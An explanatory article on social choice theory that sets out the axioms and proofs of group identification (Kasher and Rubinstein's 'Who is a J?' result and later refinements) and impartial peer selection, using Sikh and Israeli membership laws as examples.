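# Group Identification and Impartial Selection: How Members of a Group Decide Who Among Them Is Chosen

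## What is being decided when a group judges its own members?

Group identification and impartial selection are two problems in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's opinions into one collective decision. In both, a group selects some of its members based on the members' own opinions. In group identification, they decide who belongs to a category such as a people, a religion or a profession, and in impartial selection, they decide which of their peers should receive a prize, a post or a grant. The philosopher Asa Kasher and the economist Ariel Rubinstein gave group identification its standard form in 1997, and economists and computer scientists took up impartial selection about a decade later.

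A group may leave the question of who belongs to it vague until something valuable depends on the answer, as control of Sikh temples, or gurdwaras, did in Punjab. An act of 1925 provides for a board with 170 elected seats, and only Sikhs may vote for it. According to the Government of India's *Extracts from the Sikh Gurdwaras Act, 1925*, a Sikh is a person who professes the Sikh religion, and if anyone disputes a living person's status, that person's own declaration settles it. The law counts people as Sikhs if they solemnly affirm that they are Sikhs, that they believe in the Guru Granth Sahib (the Sikh scripture) and the Ten Gurus, and that they have no other religion, but not if they refuse. The right to vote is narrower: people who smoke or drink alcohol cannot register, nor, with one exception, can people who trim their hair or beard. A 1971 act for Delhi, as published on India Code,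 the government's repository of statutes, makes keeping unshorn hair part of the definition of a Sikh. The person's declaration still settles disputes, but it must now include a statement about unshorn hair, so fewer people can honestly make it.

Israel's Law of Return of 1950 gave Jews a right to immigrate but, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Law of Return (1950)* notes, did not originally define a Jew. In a letter of October 1958, which appears in the Posen Library's *Ben-Gurion, the Law of Return, and the Question of Jewish Status*, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion explained that Jews who settled in Israel became citizens at once, while anyone else needed permission to come and could apply for citizenship only after two years. The government had decided to register as Jewish any adult who declared in good faith that they were Jewish and had no other religion. It had yet to decide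 how to register children of a Jewish father and a non-Jewish mother, and Ben-Gurion consulted fifty thinkers around the world about them. The law's consolidated text, printed by Refworld (1950), now defines a Jew as someone who has a Jewish mother or has converted, and who does not belong to another religion. The dispute then shifted to who counts as a convert. In November 2026 the party Otzma Yehudit submitted a bill to recognise only conversions performed according to Jewish religious law, as Baruch (2026) reported in *Otzma Yehudit Promotes a Change in the Law of Return*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Otzma Yehudit submits Law of Return change challenging Diaspora conversion*, the bill aims to make a High Court ruling that recognised Reform and Conservative conversions meaningless.

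Prizes raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) describes a scientific award among scholars from several fields, where the candidates are the best judges of one another. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) lists many more cases, including telescope time, loans for entrepreneurs, aid for the poor and the papacy.

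In all of these cases, the voters are also the candidates. The theory of ordinary elections instead starts with separate sets of voters and candidates, and voters judge other people or policies. When the two sets are the same, voters can give opinions of themselves, and their other opinions are about fellow judges who may be rivals. The designer of the rule must decide how to treat both kinds of opinion.

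### Opinions and rules

Neither the Indian acts nor the Israeli law works by polling the group. In *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, Kasher and Rubinstein (1997) treat such questions as though a poll had taken place, and study the possible ways of counting the answers. "J" stands for any category. They call the analysis a purely logical exercise and take no side in any real dispute.

Let N = {1, ..., n} be the set of members. Each member i holds an opinion C_i, the set of members that i says belong to the group. A member may name everyone, no one, or any set in between, with or without themselves. *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems* (Fioravanti and Tohmé, 2019) calls the list C = (C_1, ..., C_n) the *opinion profile*. A *collective identity function* assigns to every possible profile one subset J of N, the members whom the group as a whole recognises. J may have any size,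 including zero.

For example, a group of five might have the opinions C_1 = {1, 2}, C_2 = {1, 2, 3}, C_3 = {1, 4}, C_4 = {1, 3, 4} and C_5 = {1, 3, 5}. In the table, each row shows one member's opinions, and each column shows the opinions about one member.

| | about 1 | about 2 | about 3 | about 4 | about 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| **Member 2** | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
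| **Member 3** | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| **Member 4** | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Member 5** | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows each member's opinion of themselves. Everyone except member 3 claims to belong. Member 3 is an awkward case because three of the other four think 3 belongs. Member 5 is also awkward, because nobody else thinks 5 belongs.

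Four simple rules read this table in four ways.

| Rule | Who belongs | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | i, if i is in C_i | {1, 2, 4, 5} |
| Majority | i, if more than half of the members name i | {1, 3} |
| Unanimity | i, if every member names i | {1} |
| Inclusive | i, if at least one member names i | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |

The liberal rule uses only the diagonal. It resembles the Punjab act and the Israeli government's policy for adults in 1958, although in both cases the state also fixed what a person had to declare. The other three rules add up each column, giving totals of 5, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and differ only in how many votes a member needs.

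There are far more rules than these. Five people with 32 possible opinions each can produce about 33.5 million profiles, and a rule may assign any of 32 outcomes to each profile. That makes too many rules to inspect one by one, so social choice theorists write down conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should meet, and work out which rules satisfy them.

### Conditions on a rule

*Consensus* is the mildest of them. It requires that j be in J if every member names j, and out of J if no member does. Any rule that meets it must admit member 1, whom all five members name.

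*Symmetry* rules out favouritism between members whom the profile gives no ground to separate. Kasher and Rubinstein set the bar for such a pair high. Members j and k are symmetric in a profile only if four things are true:

1. They have the same opinions about everyone other than j and k.
2. Every other member names both of them or neither.
3. Both name themselves, or neither does.
4. j names k exactly when k names j.

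If so, j and k must both be in or both be out. Members 4 and 5 nearly meet these conditions. Both name 1 and 3, and each names themselves but not the other. But member 3 names 4 and not 5, which breaks the second condition, so a rule may admit one and exclude the other. If member 3 dropped 4 from their list, the rule would have to admit both or exclude both.

*Monotonicity* requires that a member in J stays in after gaining a supporter, and that a member outside J stays out after losing one. Fioravanti and Tohmé give a rule that violates this condition. It admits a member if everyone names them, or if at least one person but fewer than half of the group does. Under this rule, member 2 gets in with two votes, but a third would remove them. Monotonicity restricts only what happens to the member whose support changed, so a new vote for member 2 may still alter the status of member 4.

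*Independence* limits what may affect a member's status, and it has a strong and a weak version. Under the strong version, the status of i depends only on the column about i, so i must have the same status in any two profiles where that column is the same. The weak version requires this only when every other member also has the same status in both profiles, so the status of i may depend on theirs as well. Authors differ on which version they call "independence", and a theorem that holds with one may fail with the other.

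A rule from Kasher and Rubinstein's paper satisfies weak independence but not strong independence. It applies to groups with an odd number of members and counts those who name themselves. If the count is odd, exactly those people are admitted; if it is even, exactly the rest are. In the table four members name themselves, so J = {3}. If member 1 no longer claims to belong, the count falls to three and J becomes {2, 4, 5}. Member 3 has lost their place although nobody changed their mind about member 3, so strong independence fails. Weak independence holds because, in a group of odd size, the status of everyone except member i, together with i's opinion of themselves, determines whether the count was odd or even, and therefore i's status. Nobody would want to use this rule, which also shuts out member 1 in the original table against the wishes of all five members. Kasher and Rubinstein devised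 it to show that consensus does not follow from their other conditions.

The liberal, majority, unanimity and inclusive rules satisfy every condition so far, including strong independence, yet they disagree about every member in this table except member 1. These fairness axioms therefore leave a great deal open, and the liberal rule stands out only when Kasher and Rubinstein add a condition about members' opinions of themselves.

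The four rules differ in whose opinion can settle a case. Fioravanti and Tohmé call member i *decisive* over member j if j is in J exactly when i names j, whatever anybody else thinks. Under the liberal rule, all members are decisive over themselves and nobody else. Under majority rule, in a group of five, no one is decisive over anyone. A member is *semidecisive* over j if only one direction holds, so either their yes is enough to bring j in or their no is enough to keep j out. The unanimity rule gives every member a veto over every other. The inclusive rule gives every member the power to admit, so member 5 gets in on their own vote alone. Parents commonly decide the religious affiliation of their children, which Fioravanti and Tohmé cite as a familiar example of decisiveness over other people, though such power may sound illiberal.

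### When only one can win

When the group is awarding a prize, the model changes in two ways. Members nominate others but not themselves, which removes the diagonal from the table, and the number of winners is fixed, usually at one. Holzman and Moulin let each member nominate exactly one other person, and their *nomination rule* picks a single winner for every list of nominations. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, allow any number of nominations and select a fixed number k of winners, while Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, allow up to k winners.

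The obvious method is to give the prize to whoever has the most nominations. In the same table without the diagonal, member 1 has four nominations, member 3 has three, members 2 and 4 have one each, and member 5 has none, so member 1 wins. But member 3 honestly nominated member 1. Had member 3 left that name off, the two would have tied at three, and if the organisers break ties by lot, member 3 would have had an even chance of the prize. Banning self-nomination does not prevent this, because members can still help themselves by withholding support from their closest rival.

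Changing how ties are broken does not help either. Holzman and Moulin consider a group of at least three in which each member nominates one person and everybody receives exactly one nomination. Some member j wins the tie, by whatever method. If j switches their nomination to a different person, that person has two and wins outright, so j's ballot affects whether j wins.

*Impartiality* requires that a member's report never affect whether that member wins. If everyone else's reports are held fixed, member i must either win whatever i reports or lose whatever i reports. If the rule involves chance, i's probability of winning must not vary with i's report. The liberal rule for group identification is the opposite extreme, since only a member's report about themselves affects whether they belong. Each idea suits its setting, because a claim to be a Sikh is some evidence of being one, while a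 claim to deserve the prize is little evidence of deserving it.

The case for impartiality depends on a view of what members want. Moulin (2010), in *Impartial decision making among peers*, divides a decision about a prize into two parts. Whether I win is a matter of self-interest, and who should win if I do not is a matter of opinion. If the two are separate, an impartial rule can use members' opinions while ensuring that no member's ballot affects whether that member wins. This removes the reason to lie but gives members no positive reason to be honest. The theory assumes that people who gain nothing by lying will report what they think.

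*Strategy-proofness* is the more general idea. A rule is strategy-proof if no member can ever get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Alon and colleagues assume that members care only about their own selection, with a value of one for winning and zero for losing. Under that assumption, strategy-proofness and impartiality are equivalent. An impartial rule is strategy-proof because members' reports can't affect their own selection, which is all they care about. Conversely, if a rule is not impartial, then for some fixed reports from the others, some member wins with one ballot and loses with another. Either ballot could be that member's honest opinion. If the losing one is honest, the member gains by casting the winning one, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

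When members also care who wins in their place, a rule can be strategy-proof without being impartial, or impartial without being strategy-proof. Alon and colleagues consider members who get some extra satisfaction from each of their own nominees who wins. If that satisfaction is at least as great as that of winning themselves, a rule that picks the most-nominated members is strategy-proof but not impartial. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, study people who put their own chance of selection first, and who help friends and block enemies only when that chance stays the same. Even this weak interest in others can stop an impartial rule from being strategy-proof. Suppose that member 2 alone chooses the winner and cannot win. This rule is impartial because no one's ballot affects their own chance of winning. But if member 2 is a friend of member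 4, member 2 does better by naming member 4, even while thinking that member 1 deserves the prize.

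## When do reasonable conditions leave only self-declaration?

Kasher and Rubinstein add a condition about members' opinions of themselves, called the *liberal principle*. If at least one member names themselves, J must not be empty, and if at least one member does not name themselves, J must not be the whole group. Çengelci (2006), in *Collective Identity Determination as an Aggregation*, states equivalently that the group may recognise nobody only if nobody claims to belong, and everybody only if everybody does.

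The principle looks weak because it restricts only two outcomes, "nobody" and "everybody". A group of five has 30 other possible outcomes, and the principle allows any of them in any profile. If someone claims to belong, it requires only that somebody gets in, not necessarily that person. A rule that always admits member 1 and no one else satisfies the principle in any group of two or more.

Even so, only the liberal rule, of the four simple rules, always satisfies it. In the five-person table, the inclusive rule admits everyone even though member 3 does not claim to belong. If all five members named only themselves, the majority and unanimity rules would admit nobody even though everybody claimed to belong.

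Kasher and Rubinstein prove in their first theorem that the liberal rule is the only one that satisfies consensus, symmetry, monotonicity, weak independence and the liberal principle. For a group of five, the number of possible rules is 32 to the power of about 33.5 million, and only the liberal rule meets all five conditions.

### The proof in three profiles

Suppose a rule other than self-declaration meets all five conditions. Then in some profile it either excludes a member who names themselves or admits a member who does not. Member 4 in the five-person table illustrates the first case. Only members 3 and 4 name member 4, so majority rule excludes member 4. The proof derives a contradiction from assuming that a rule meeting all five conditions does the same.

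| Profile | Opinions | Who belongs | Conditions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P1** | C_1 = {1, 2}, C_2 = {1, 2, 3}, C_3 = {1, 4}, C_4 = {1, 3, 4}, C_5 = {1, 3, 5} | not 4 | none; this is the assumption |
| **P2** | as in P1, except that C_3 = {1} | not 4; say {1, 3} | monotonicity |
| **P3** | C_1 = {1}, C_3 = {3}, C_4 = {4}; C_2 and C_5 are empty | {1, 3, 4} | consensus, symmetry, liberal principle |

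In P2, member 4 loses every supporter except 4. Monotonicity keeps 4 out, because nobody can get in by losing support. It does not determine which of the other members belong in P2, so let M be the set of those who do. The table uses M = {1, 3}, but the argument works for any set without member 4.

In P3, member 4 and everyone in M name only themselves, and the others name nobody. No one names 2 or 5, so consensus excludes them. Members 1, 3 and 4 are symmetric because each names only themselves and is named by no one else, so the rule must admit all three or none. Admitting none would leave J empty although three people claimed to belong, which would violate the liberal principle. So J is {1, 3, 4}.

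In both P2 and P3, only member 4 names member 4, members 1 and 3 are in the group, and members 2 and 5 are not. Weak independence therefore requires member 4 to have the same status in both. This is a contradiction, because member 4 belongs to the group in P3 but not in P2. Majority rule avoids it only because it admits nobody in P3, which breaks the liberal principle.

Kasher and Rubinstein leave the case of a wrongful admission to "analogous arguments". An example is member 3, whom majority rule admits without 3's own vote. If everyone except 3 names 3, monotonicity keeps 3 in. Now suppose that 3 and everyone the rule excludes at that point name the whole group except themselves, while the rest name the whole group. Consensus admits the rest. Symmetry requires the same status for 3 and the excluded members, and the liberal principle rules out admitting them all, since J would then be the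 whole group, so they are all out. Member 3 is now excluded although neither the opinions about 3 nor anyone else's status has changed, which violates weak independence.

Together, consensus and the liberal principle can let one person overrule everyone else. Suppose member 4 names only themselves and the other four members name nobody. Consensus excludes those four, so J is either {4} or empty, and the liberal principle requires {4}. Craven (2022), in *Self-designation and group allocation*, makes the same observation about a version of the theorem for more than two categories, as when a musicians' convention sorts its delegates by genre. Two of Craven's conditions already let a person's own view prevail against unanimous opposition in certain profiles, and the full set extends this to all profiles.

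Kasher and Rubinstein's proof needs symmetry only because it uses the weak version of independence. Under the strong version, P2 can be compared directly with the profile in which member 4 names only themselves and the others name nobody. Member 4 is excluded in P2 but included in the other profile, which gives the contradiction without symmetry. The weak version applies only if everyone else's status also matches across the two profiles, so P3 has to bring the members of M back in, and symmetry ensures that they and member 4 are included together.

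### Three conditions are enough

Kasher and Rubinstein also claim that the theorem needs all five conditions. For each condition, they offer a rule meant to break it and satisfy the other four, but two of these rules do not do this.

Their rule for consensus depends on whether an odd or an even number of people name themselves. If nobody does, the number is zero, which is even, so the rule admits everyone and violates the liberal principle.

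Their rule for monotonicity admits exactly those members who name only themselves. If everyone names everyone, it admits nobody, which violates both consensus and the liberal principle. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) points out the faults in both rules and shows that this one also violates weak independence. Suppose that in a group of three, members 1 and 2 name only themselves and member 3 names only member 1. The rule admits 1 and 2. If member 2 also names 3, the rule no longer admits 2, although nobody has changed their mind about 2 and the other two keep their status. The rule does not even violate monotonicity. Admitted members already name themselves, so a new vote for one of them must come from someone else and leaves that member's own list unchanged.

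Sung and Dimitrov prove that the liberal rule is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, weak independence and the liberal principle. The liberal rule also satisfies consensus and monotonicity, so these two conditions follow from the other three, and there can be no example of a rule that satisfies those three but violates consensus or monotonicity.

Their proof begins with profiles in which everyone submits the same list S. The members on the list are symmetric with one another, and so are the members off it, so the outcome must be nobody, everybody, exactly those on the list, or exactly those off it. If the list is empty, nobody claims to belong, so the liberal principle rules out "everybody" and J is empty. Similarly, if the list contains the whole group, J is the whole group.

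Now let the list contain only member 1. Member 1 claims to belong and the others do not, so the liberal principle rules out both "nobody" and "everybody". That leaves {1} or everyone except 1. Suppose J were everyone except 1, and compare this profile with the one in which everyone names the whole group. In both profiles everyone names member 1 and all the others are in J, but 1 would be outside J in the first and inside it in the second. Weak independence forbids this, so J is {1}. Similar comparisons for lists that omit one member, then for lists of two, and so on, show that the outcome for every shared list S is S itself.

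Consensus follows quickly. Suppose that everyone names member i but the rule leaves i out. Now let everyone instead submit the same list, made up of i and the members the rule had admitted. The outcome is then that list. Everyone still names i and no one else's status has changed, but i is now admitted, which contradicts weak independence. The same argument shows that a member whom nobody names is left out.

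Doing without monotonicity is harder. In the three-profile proof, monotonicity made it possible to remove member 3's vote for member 4. Without it, member 3 must keep naming 4, so that the opinions about 4 never change. Sung and Dimitrov sort the members by whether they are in and whether they name the disputed person, and build new profiles from the resulting groups. For the five-person table, with J again assumed to be {1, 3}, two profiles are enough:

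- **Q1:** Members 3 and 4 each name {1, 3, 4}, and members 1, 2 and 5 each name {1}. Consensus admits 1 and excludes 2 and 5, and symmetry gives 3 and 4 the same status. If both got in, the outcome would differ from the original one only in the status of 4, which weak independence forbids. So both are out and J is {1}.
- **Q2:** Member 1 names only 1, member 4 names only 4, member 3 names {1, 4}, and members 2 and 5 name nobody. Consensus excludes 2, 3 and 5. Members 1 and 4 are symmetric, and the liberal principle forbids excluding both, so J is {1, 4}.

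In both Q1 and Q2, only members 3 and 4 name 4, and everyone other than 4 has the same status in Q1 as in Q2. Yet 4 is excluded in Q1 and included in Q2, so weak independence fails and no such rule exists.

All three conditions are needed. For each one, Sung and Dimitrov give a rule that breaks it but satisfies the other two, though no group would want to use these rules. Always admitting only member 1 breaks symmetry, and always admitting nobody breaks the liberal principle. The rule that breaks weak independence follows people's own declarations when everyone or no one claims to belong, and otherwise admits exactly those who do not claim to.

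Three of Kasher and Rubinstein's original examples are more instructive because each breaks exactly one of the five conditions. The unanimity rule breaks the liberal principle. The second rule breaks symmetry. It lets everyone except member 1 decide for themselves, and admits member 1 only if everyone names 1 or if 1 is the only person who claims to belong. The third rule breaks weak independence. It starts with the people whom everyone names, then repeatedly adds anyone who claims to belong and whom all the people already admitted name. If no one is named by everyone, it admits everyone who claims to belong.

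### Which condition should an opponent reject?

Kasher and Rubinstein compare their theorem with the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, in which a few appealing conditions on combining people's rankings leave only dictatorship. Their theorem does not necessarily support self-declaration, just as Arrow's does not support dictatorship. People who object to self-declaration in a particular case can use the theorem to see which conditions they might dispute. They have to reject at least one, because nobody can consistently accept all the conditions for a group and still want a majority to decide who belongs.

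Kasher did not adopt the liberal principle because he did not think fairness implied it. He was looking for a method derived from fairness alone, with no opinion privileged at the outset. His own recursive method satisfies the other four conditions. Kasher and Rubinstein suggest that what fairness requires depends on the kind of group, and that it seems to require some self-determination in political groups but not in professional ones.

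The suspicion that the theorem assumes what it proves is also partly justified. Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, remark that the liberal principle explicitly gives special status to a person's opinion of themselves, and neither symmetry nor weak independence gives that opinion any extra weight. Sung and Dimitrov also take their result as a sign of the principle's strength. But the principle does not imply self-declaration on its own, since the rule that always admits only member 1 satisfies it and ignores everyone's opinion.

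According to Craven, a critic of self-declaration must give up at least one of five conditions. Sung and Dimitrov's result narrows the choice for Kasher and Rubinstein's original conditions. Symmetry, weak independence and the liberal principle force the liberal rule even without consensus and monotonicity, so the critic must reject at least one of those three.

Rejecting symmetry means treating two people differently when the opinions give no reason to. This is hard to justify if opinions are the group's only evidence. A critic may want to use other evidence. Craven's example is someone who holds that a person is a J only if their mother is one. That critic rejects settling membership by combining opinions, and the theorem does not apply to a rule that checks birth records.

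Craven thinks weak independence is harder to fault. To reject it, a critic must defend a case in which people change their minds about others and the only result is that one person, about whom nobody has changed their mind, gains or loses a place. Craven compares this to a tax on coffee that changes the price of cocoa and nothing else. But Kasher and Rubinstein's rule with a growing core produces such a case, and it is not absurd. Let C_1 = {1, 2, 3}, C_2 = {1, 2} and C_3 = {1, 3}. (Their printed example leaves 3 out of C_3, so that member 3 never gets in; this version corrects it.) Everyone names member 1, who forms the core. Members 2 and 3 claim to belong and member 1 names both, so all three get in. Now suppose member 3 decides that 2 belongs as well. Everyone then names 2, who joins the core. Because 2 does not name 3, member 3 loses their place, while members 1 and 2 keep theirs.

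A club in which the undisputed members must approve everyone else could work like this. The drawback is that member 3 loses a place by acknowledging member 2.

Samet and Schmeidler give another reason to doubt the strong version of independence. If a committee has a fixed number of seats, whether one candidate should get a seat depends on how good the others are. This objection does not apply to weak independence, which always holds when the number of seats is fixed, because that number and the status of everyone else determine the last person's status. If there is at least one seat and fewer seats than members, the liberal principle holds too. By Sung and Dimitrov's theorem, only the liberal rule satisfies both conditions and symmetry. The liberal rule cannot fix the number of seats, so a rule that fills such a committee must violate symmetry. For example, symmetry fails when everyone submits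 an empty list, because the rule must still choose some members and not others.

That leaves the liberal principle. Craven considers its counterpart, "accountability", the most vulnerable of the conditions in Craven's version. Majority rule satisfies the other four. Craven describes students who grade one another's contributions to a group project and are tempted to overrate their own. A tutor could reasonably refuse to let any student pass on their own word alone. Fioravanti and Tohmé likewise argue that students' opinions of themselves should not determine their standing in a classroom.

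If the principle is rejected, a category may stay empty while people claim to belong to it. Craven points out that someone who disputes a census based on self-declaration has to argue that an empty category can be better than one that contains a person merely because they say they belong. An empty category is easy to accept for a professional qualification, because it is quite possible that none of this year's candidates is competent. It is much harder to tell several people who profess a religion that nobody in the country belongs to it.

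Someone who thinks that a claim is not enough for membership, but that nobody should become a member against their will, can avoid pure self-declaration by rejecting only half of the principle. They can drop the requirement that J not be empty when someone claims to belong, and keep the requirement that J not be everybody when someone declines. The unanimity rule violates the first requirement and satisfies the second, as does a rule that admits people only if they claim to belong and a majority agrees. Both rules satisfy consensus, symmetry, monotonicity and strong independence.

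Rejecting the liberal principle does not rule out the liberal rule, because other sets of conditions also lead to it. In *Group Identification*, Miller requires that the list of members stay the same if the group splits one question of membership into two. For example, the group might decide who is a French doctor by asking separately who is French and who is a doctor. Under Miller's two conditions of this kind, a single opinion decides each person's membership. If the rule must also be anonymous, that opinion has to be the person's own.

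Samet and Schmeidler start from the idea that a group should define itself, so they require the outcome to stay the same if people outside J change their opinions about people inside it. They combine this with monotonicity, strong independence and duality, under which asking who is not a J must divide people the same way as asking who is. Only the liberal rule, under which each person decides only about themselves, satisfies all four conditions. This is awkward for opponents of self-declaration who say that only the members of a people may decide who belongs to it. If they accept the other three conditions and interpret that demand as Samet and Schmeidler do, they are left with self-declaration.

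## What changes when members may decide about one another?

The liberal principle concerns only what people say about themselves, but the decision often belongs to someone else, as when parents settle a child's religion. Fioravanti and Tohmé point out that even liberal societies let people decide about others, such as children and students. They replace the liberal principle with conditions that give members power over somebody, either themselves or another person.

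| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every member is decisive over someone. |
| Minimal decisiveness | At least two members are decisive, each over a different person. |
| Minimal semidecisiveness | At least two members are semidecisive, each over a different person. |
| Extreme liberalism | If anyone names anyone, J is not empty. If anyone leaves anyone out, J is not the whole group. |

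The first three adapt an idea of the economist Amartya Sen, as *Asking Infinite Voters ‘Who is a J?’ and some Group Identification Problem* (Fioravanti, 2016) explains. In 1970 Sen showed that when a society ranks whole states of affairs and at least two people each have the final say over one pair of alternatives, it cannot always respect the preferences everybody shares. In group identification, giving everyone the final say about somebody causes no such conflict.

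### Everyone decides about exactly one person

Two members can't both be decisive over the same person. If members 1 and 2 were both decisive over member 4, and only member 1 named 4, then 4 would have to be both in and out. So under decisiveness, the members of a group of five must decide about five different people, which is everyone in the group. Each member decides about exactly one person, and each person's status depends on exactly one member's opinion.

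Such a rule is a *permutation rule*, because it pairs the members with the people they decide about, using everyone once on each side. A group of five has 120 of them. The liberal rule is the one that pairs all members with themselves. In another, member 1 decides about 2, member 2 about 3, and so on around a circle. Applied to the five-person table, it gives this result:

| Who decides | About whom | Their opinion | Result |
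|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | 2 | yes | 2 is in |
| **Member 2** | 3 | yes | 3 is in |
| **Member 3** | 4 | yes | 4 is in |
| **Member 4** | 5 | no | 5 is out |
| **Member 5** | 1 | yes | 1 is in |

This rule includes member 3, who does not claim to belong, and excludes member 5, who does. Unlike the liberal rule, it is impartial, because no member's report affects their own status.

Every permutation rule satisfies consensus, monotonicity and strong independence. A single person decides whether member 5 gets in, so 5 is in if everyone names 5 and out if nobody does. Gaining a supporter cannot remove 5, and opinions about other people have no effect on 5. Fioravanti and Tohmé conclude that a planner who adopts decisiveness gets these three conditions as well.

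Permutation rules are among the one-vote rules that Miller derives from other conditions. Under a one-vote rule, a single opinion about each person settles that person's status. Dictatorship is also a one-vote rule, since the dictator's opinion is the one that counts for each person, but it is not a permutation rule, because one member decides about everybody.

Decisiveness is a poor model of parental authority. In a group of two parents and their two children, if each parent decides about one child, the children are left to decide about the parents. A single parent of two children could not decide for both, because a permutation rule allows each member only one decision. Minimal decisiveness fits families better. It can give two parents power over one child each without giving the children power over anyone, and it leaves open how to decide about the parents.

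The counting argument also works only for finite groups. Fioravanti (2018), in *Modelos matemáticos en social choice*, also considers infinite groups, because they are relevant when a group changes over time or is subject to uncertainty. Suppose member 1 decides about member 2, member 2 about member 3, and so on without end. Every member is then decisive, but nobody decides about member 1. A rule could exclude member 1 even when everyone names member 1, so decisiveness does not imply consensus in an infinite group.

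### Symmetry removes power over others

In a group of three or more, the liberal rule is the only permutation rule that satisfies symmetry. Suppose that member 1 decides about member 2. Each member decides about only one person, so someone else must decide about any third member, 3. If member 1 names 2 and 3 and everyone else names nobody, then 2 is chosen and 3 is not, which violates symmetry because 2 and 3 are in the same position.

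Members 2 and 3 are symmetric in this profile. Neither names anyone, member 1 names both, and nobody else names either. But the rule treats them differently. Member 2 gets in because member 1 decides about 2 and names 2, while member 3 stays out because the person who decides about 3 names nobody. The same argument works for any member who decides about another, so symmetry requires each member to decide about themselves.

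Suppose that, in the profile from this proof, member 1 is a parent, member 2 is their child and member 3 is a neighbour's child. The parent says that both children belong, and nobody else names anyone. If parents decide for their own children, the rule should admit only the parent's own child. Symmetry forbids this because the two children have the same position in the opinion profile, which does not record family relationships. Someone who supports parental authority therefore has good reason to reject symmetry, or to insist that it apply only to people in the same family position.

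A group of two is an exception. Suppose member 1 decides about member 2, and member 2 decides about member 1. The two can be symmetric only if each names the other or neither does. Both get in if each names the other, and both stay out if neither does, so the rule satisfies symmetry. It also satisfies consensus, monotonicity and strong independence, although neither member has any say about themselves. The earlier proof doesn't apply because there is no third person to compare with member 2.

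The liberal principle rules out even the swap. If member 1 names only themselves and member 2 names nobody, the swap lets nobody in, although member 1 claims to belong. The same happens in a larger group under any permutation rule that lets somebody else decide about member 1, if member 1 names only themselves and everyone else names nobody. Fioravanti and Tohmé note that the liberal rule is the only rule that satisfies both the liberal principle and decisiveness.

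Symmetry is a demanding condition, and weaker fairness conditions allow more rules. *Fairness in group identification* replaces symmetry with the substantially weaker "equal treatment of equals". Combined with a form of independence and a condition that excludes degenerate rules, equal treatment allows the liberal rule and three other families of rules. Further conditions are needed to rule out those three families.

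### Are two decisive members enough?

Requiring everyone to be decisive is a strong assumption. The 2019 preprint of Fioravanti and Tohmé's paper, which the *Journal of Classification* published in 2021, includes a false corollary that requires only two decisive members. According to this corollary, the liberal rule is the only one that satisfies both minimal decisiveness and symmetry, but a rule for a group of three is a counterexample.

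Let members 1 and 2 decide for themselves. If member 3 is symmetric to 1 or to 2, let member 3 decide for themselves too. In all other profiles, admit member 3 only if everyone names 3. Minimal decisiveness holds because members 1 and 2 are decisive over themselves. Symmetry holds because symmetric members either both name themselves or both do not, and member 3 follows their own opinion whenever they are symmetric to someone. But this is not the liberal rule:

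| C_1 | C_2 | C_3 | Liberal rule | This rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | {3} | {3} | nobody |
| {1} | empty | {3} | {1, 3} | {1, 3} |
| {1, 2} | empty | {3} | {1, 3} | {1} |

In the first row, member 3 is the only one who claims to belong, so 3 is not symmetric to anyone and needs everyone's support. This rule excludes 3, while the liberal rule includes 3.

The rule also violates even weak independence, as the second and third rows show. In the second row, members 1 and 3 are symmetric, so 3 is included. In the third, member 1 has added 2 to their list, which ends the symmetry, and 3 is excluded, although nobody has changed their mind about 3 and members 1 and 2 have kept their status.

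Adding strong independence makes the corollary true for groups of three or more. In fact, one decisive member is then enough. Suppose that member 1 is decisive over themselves, and take any set of opinions about member 3. Build a profile in which the opinions about member 1 mirror them:

1. Member 1 has the same opinion of themselves as member 3 has of themselves.
2. Member 3 has the same opinion of member 1 as member 1 has of member 3.
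3. Everyone else names both of them or neither, according to their opinion of member 3.
4. Nobody names any other person.

Members 1 and 3 are symmetric in this profile, so they have the same status. Member 1 gets in exactly when they name themselves, so the same is true of member 3. By strong independence, this remains true whatever opinions people hold about others. Member 3 is therefore decisive over themselves, and the same argument applies to every other member.

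If member 1 is instead decisive over member 2, mirroring the opinions about 2 and 3 shows that member 1 must also be decisive over member 3. Mirroring the opinions about 1 and 2 shows that member 2 is decisive over member 1, and mirroring those about 1 and 3 shows that member 3 is too. But members 2 and 3 can't both be decisive over member 1, since they may disagree, so this case is impossible. Under symmetry and strong independence, therefore, nobody in a group of three or more can have full power over another person.

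Fioravanti's slides from 2016 state the corollary with consensus, monotonicity and independence as additional conditions. That version is correct for three or more members if independence is the strong kind. Weak independence, which Kasher and Rubinstein use in their theorem, is not enough. Again let members 1 and 2 decide for themselves, and admit member 3 if 3 claims to belong and at least one of two things is true:

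- Member 1 or member 2 also claims to belong.
- Members 1 and 2 both name member 3.

This rule satisfies consensus because member 3 gets in if everyone names them and stays out if nobody does. It satisfies monotonicity because another vote for 3 can only help 3. It satisfies symmetry because if a member is symmetric to 3, either both claim to belong and both get in, or neither does and both stay out.

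The rule also satisfies weak independence. The final status of members 1 and 2 shows whether they claim to belong, so their status and the opinions about member 3 together determine whether 3 is admitted. Yet if member 3 names only themselves and the others name nobody, the rule admits nobody, while the liberal rule admits 3. The corollary is therefore false under weak independence, even with all three additional conditions.

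Dropping symmetry allows two members to have full power over themselves while the group decides about the rest. In a group of five, members 1 and 2 could decide for themselves while a majority decides about members 3, 4 and 5. This rule satisfies minimal decisiveness, consensus, monotonicity and strong independence, but giving members 1 and 2 a right that the others lack is hard to justify.

### Power in one direction

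Members may instead have only the power to admit someone or only the power to exclude someone. Minimal semidecisiveness requires no more than this, and several quite different rules satisfy it together with consensus, symmetry, monotonicity and strong independence.

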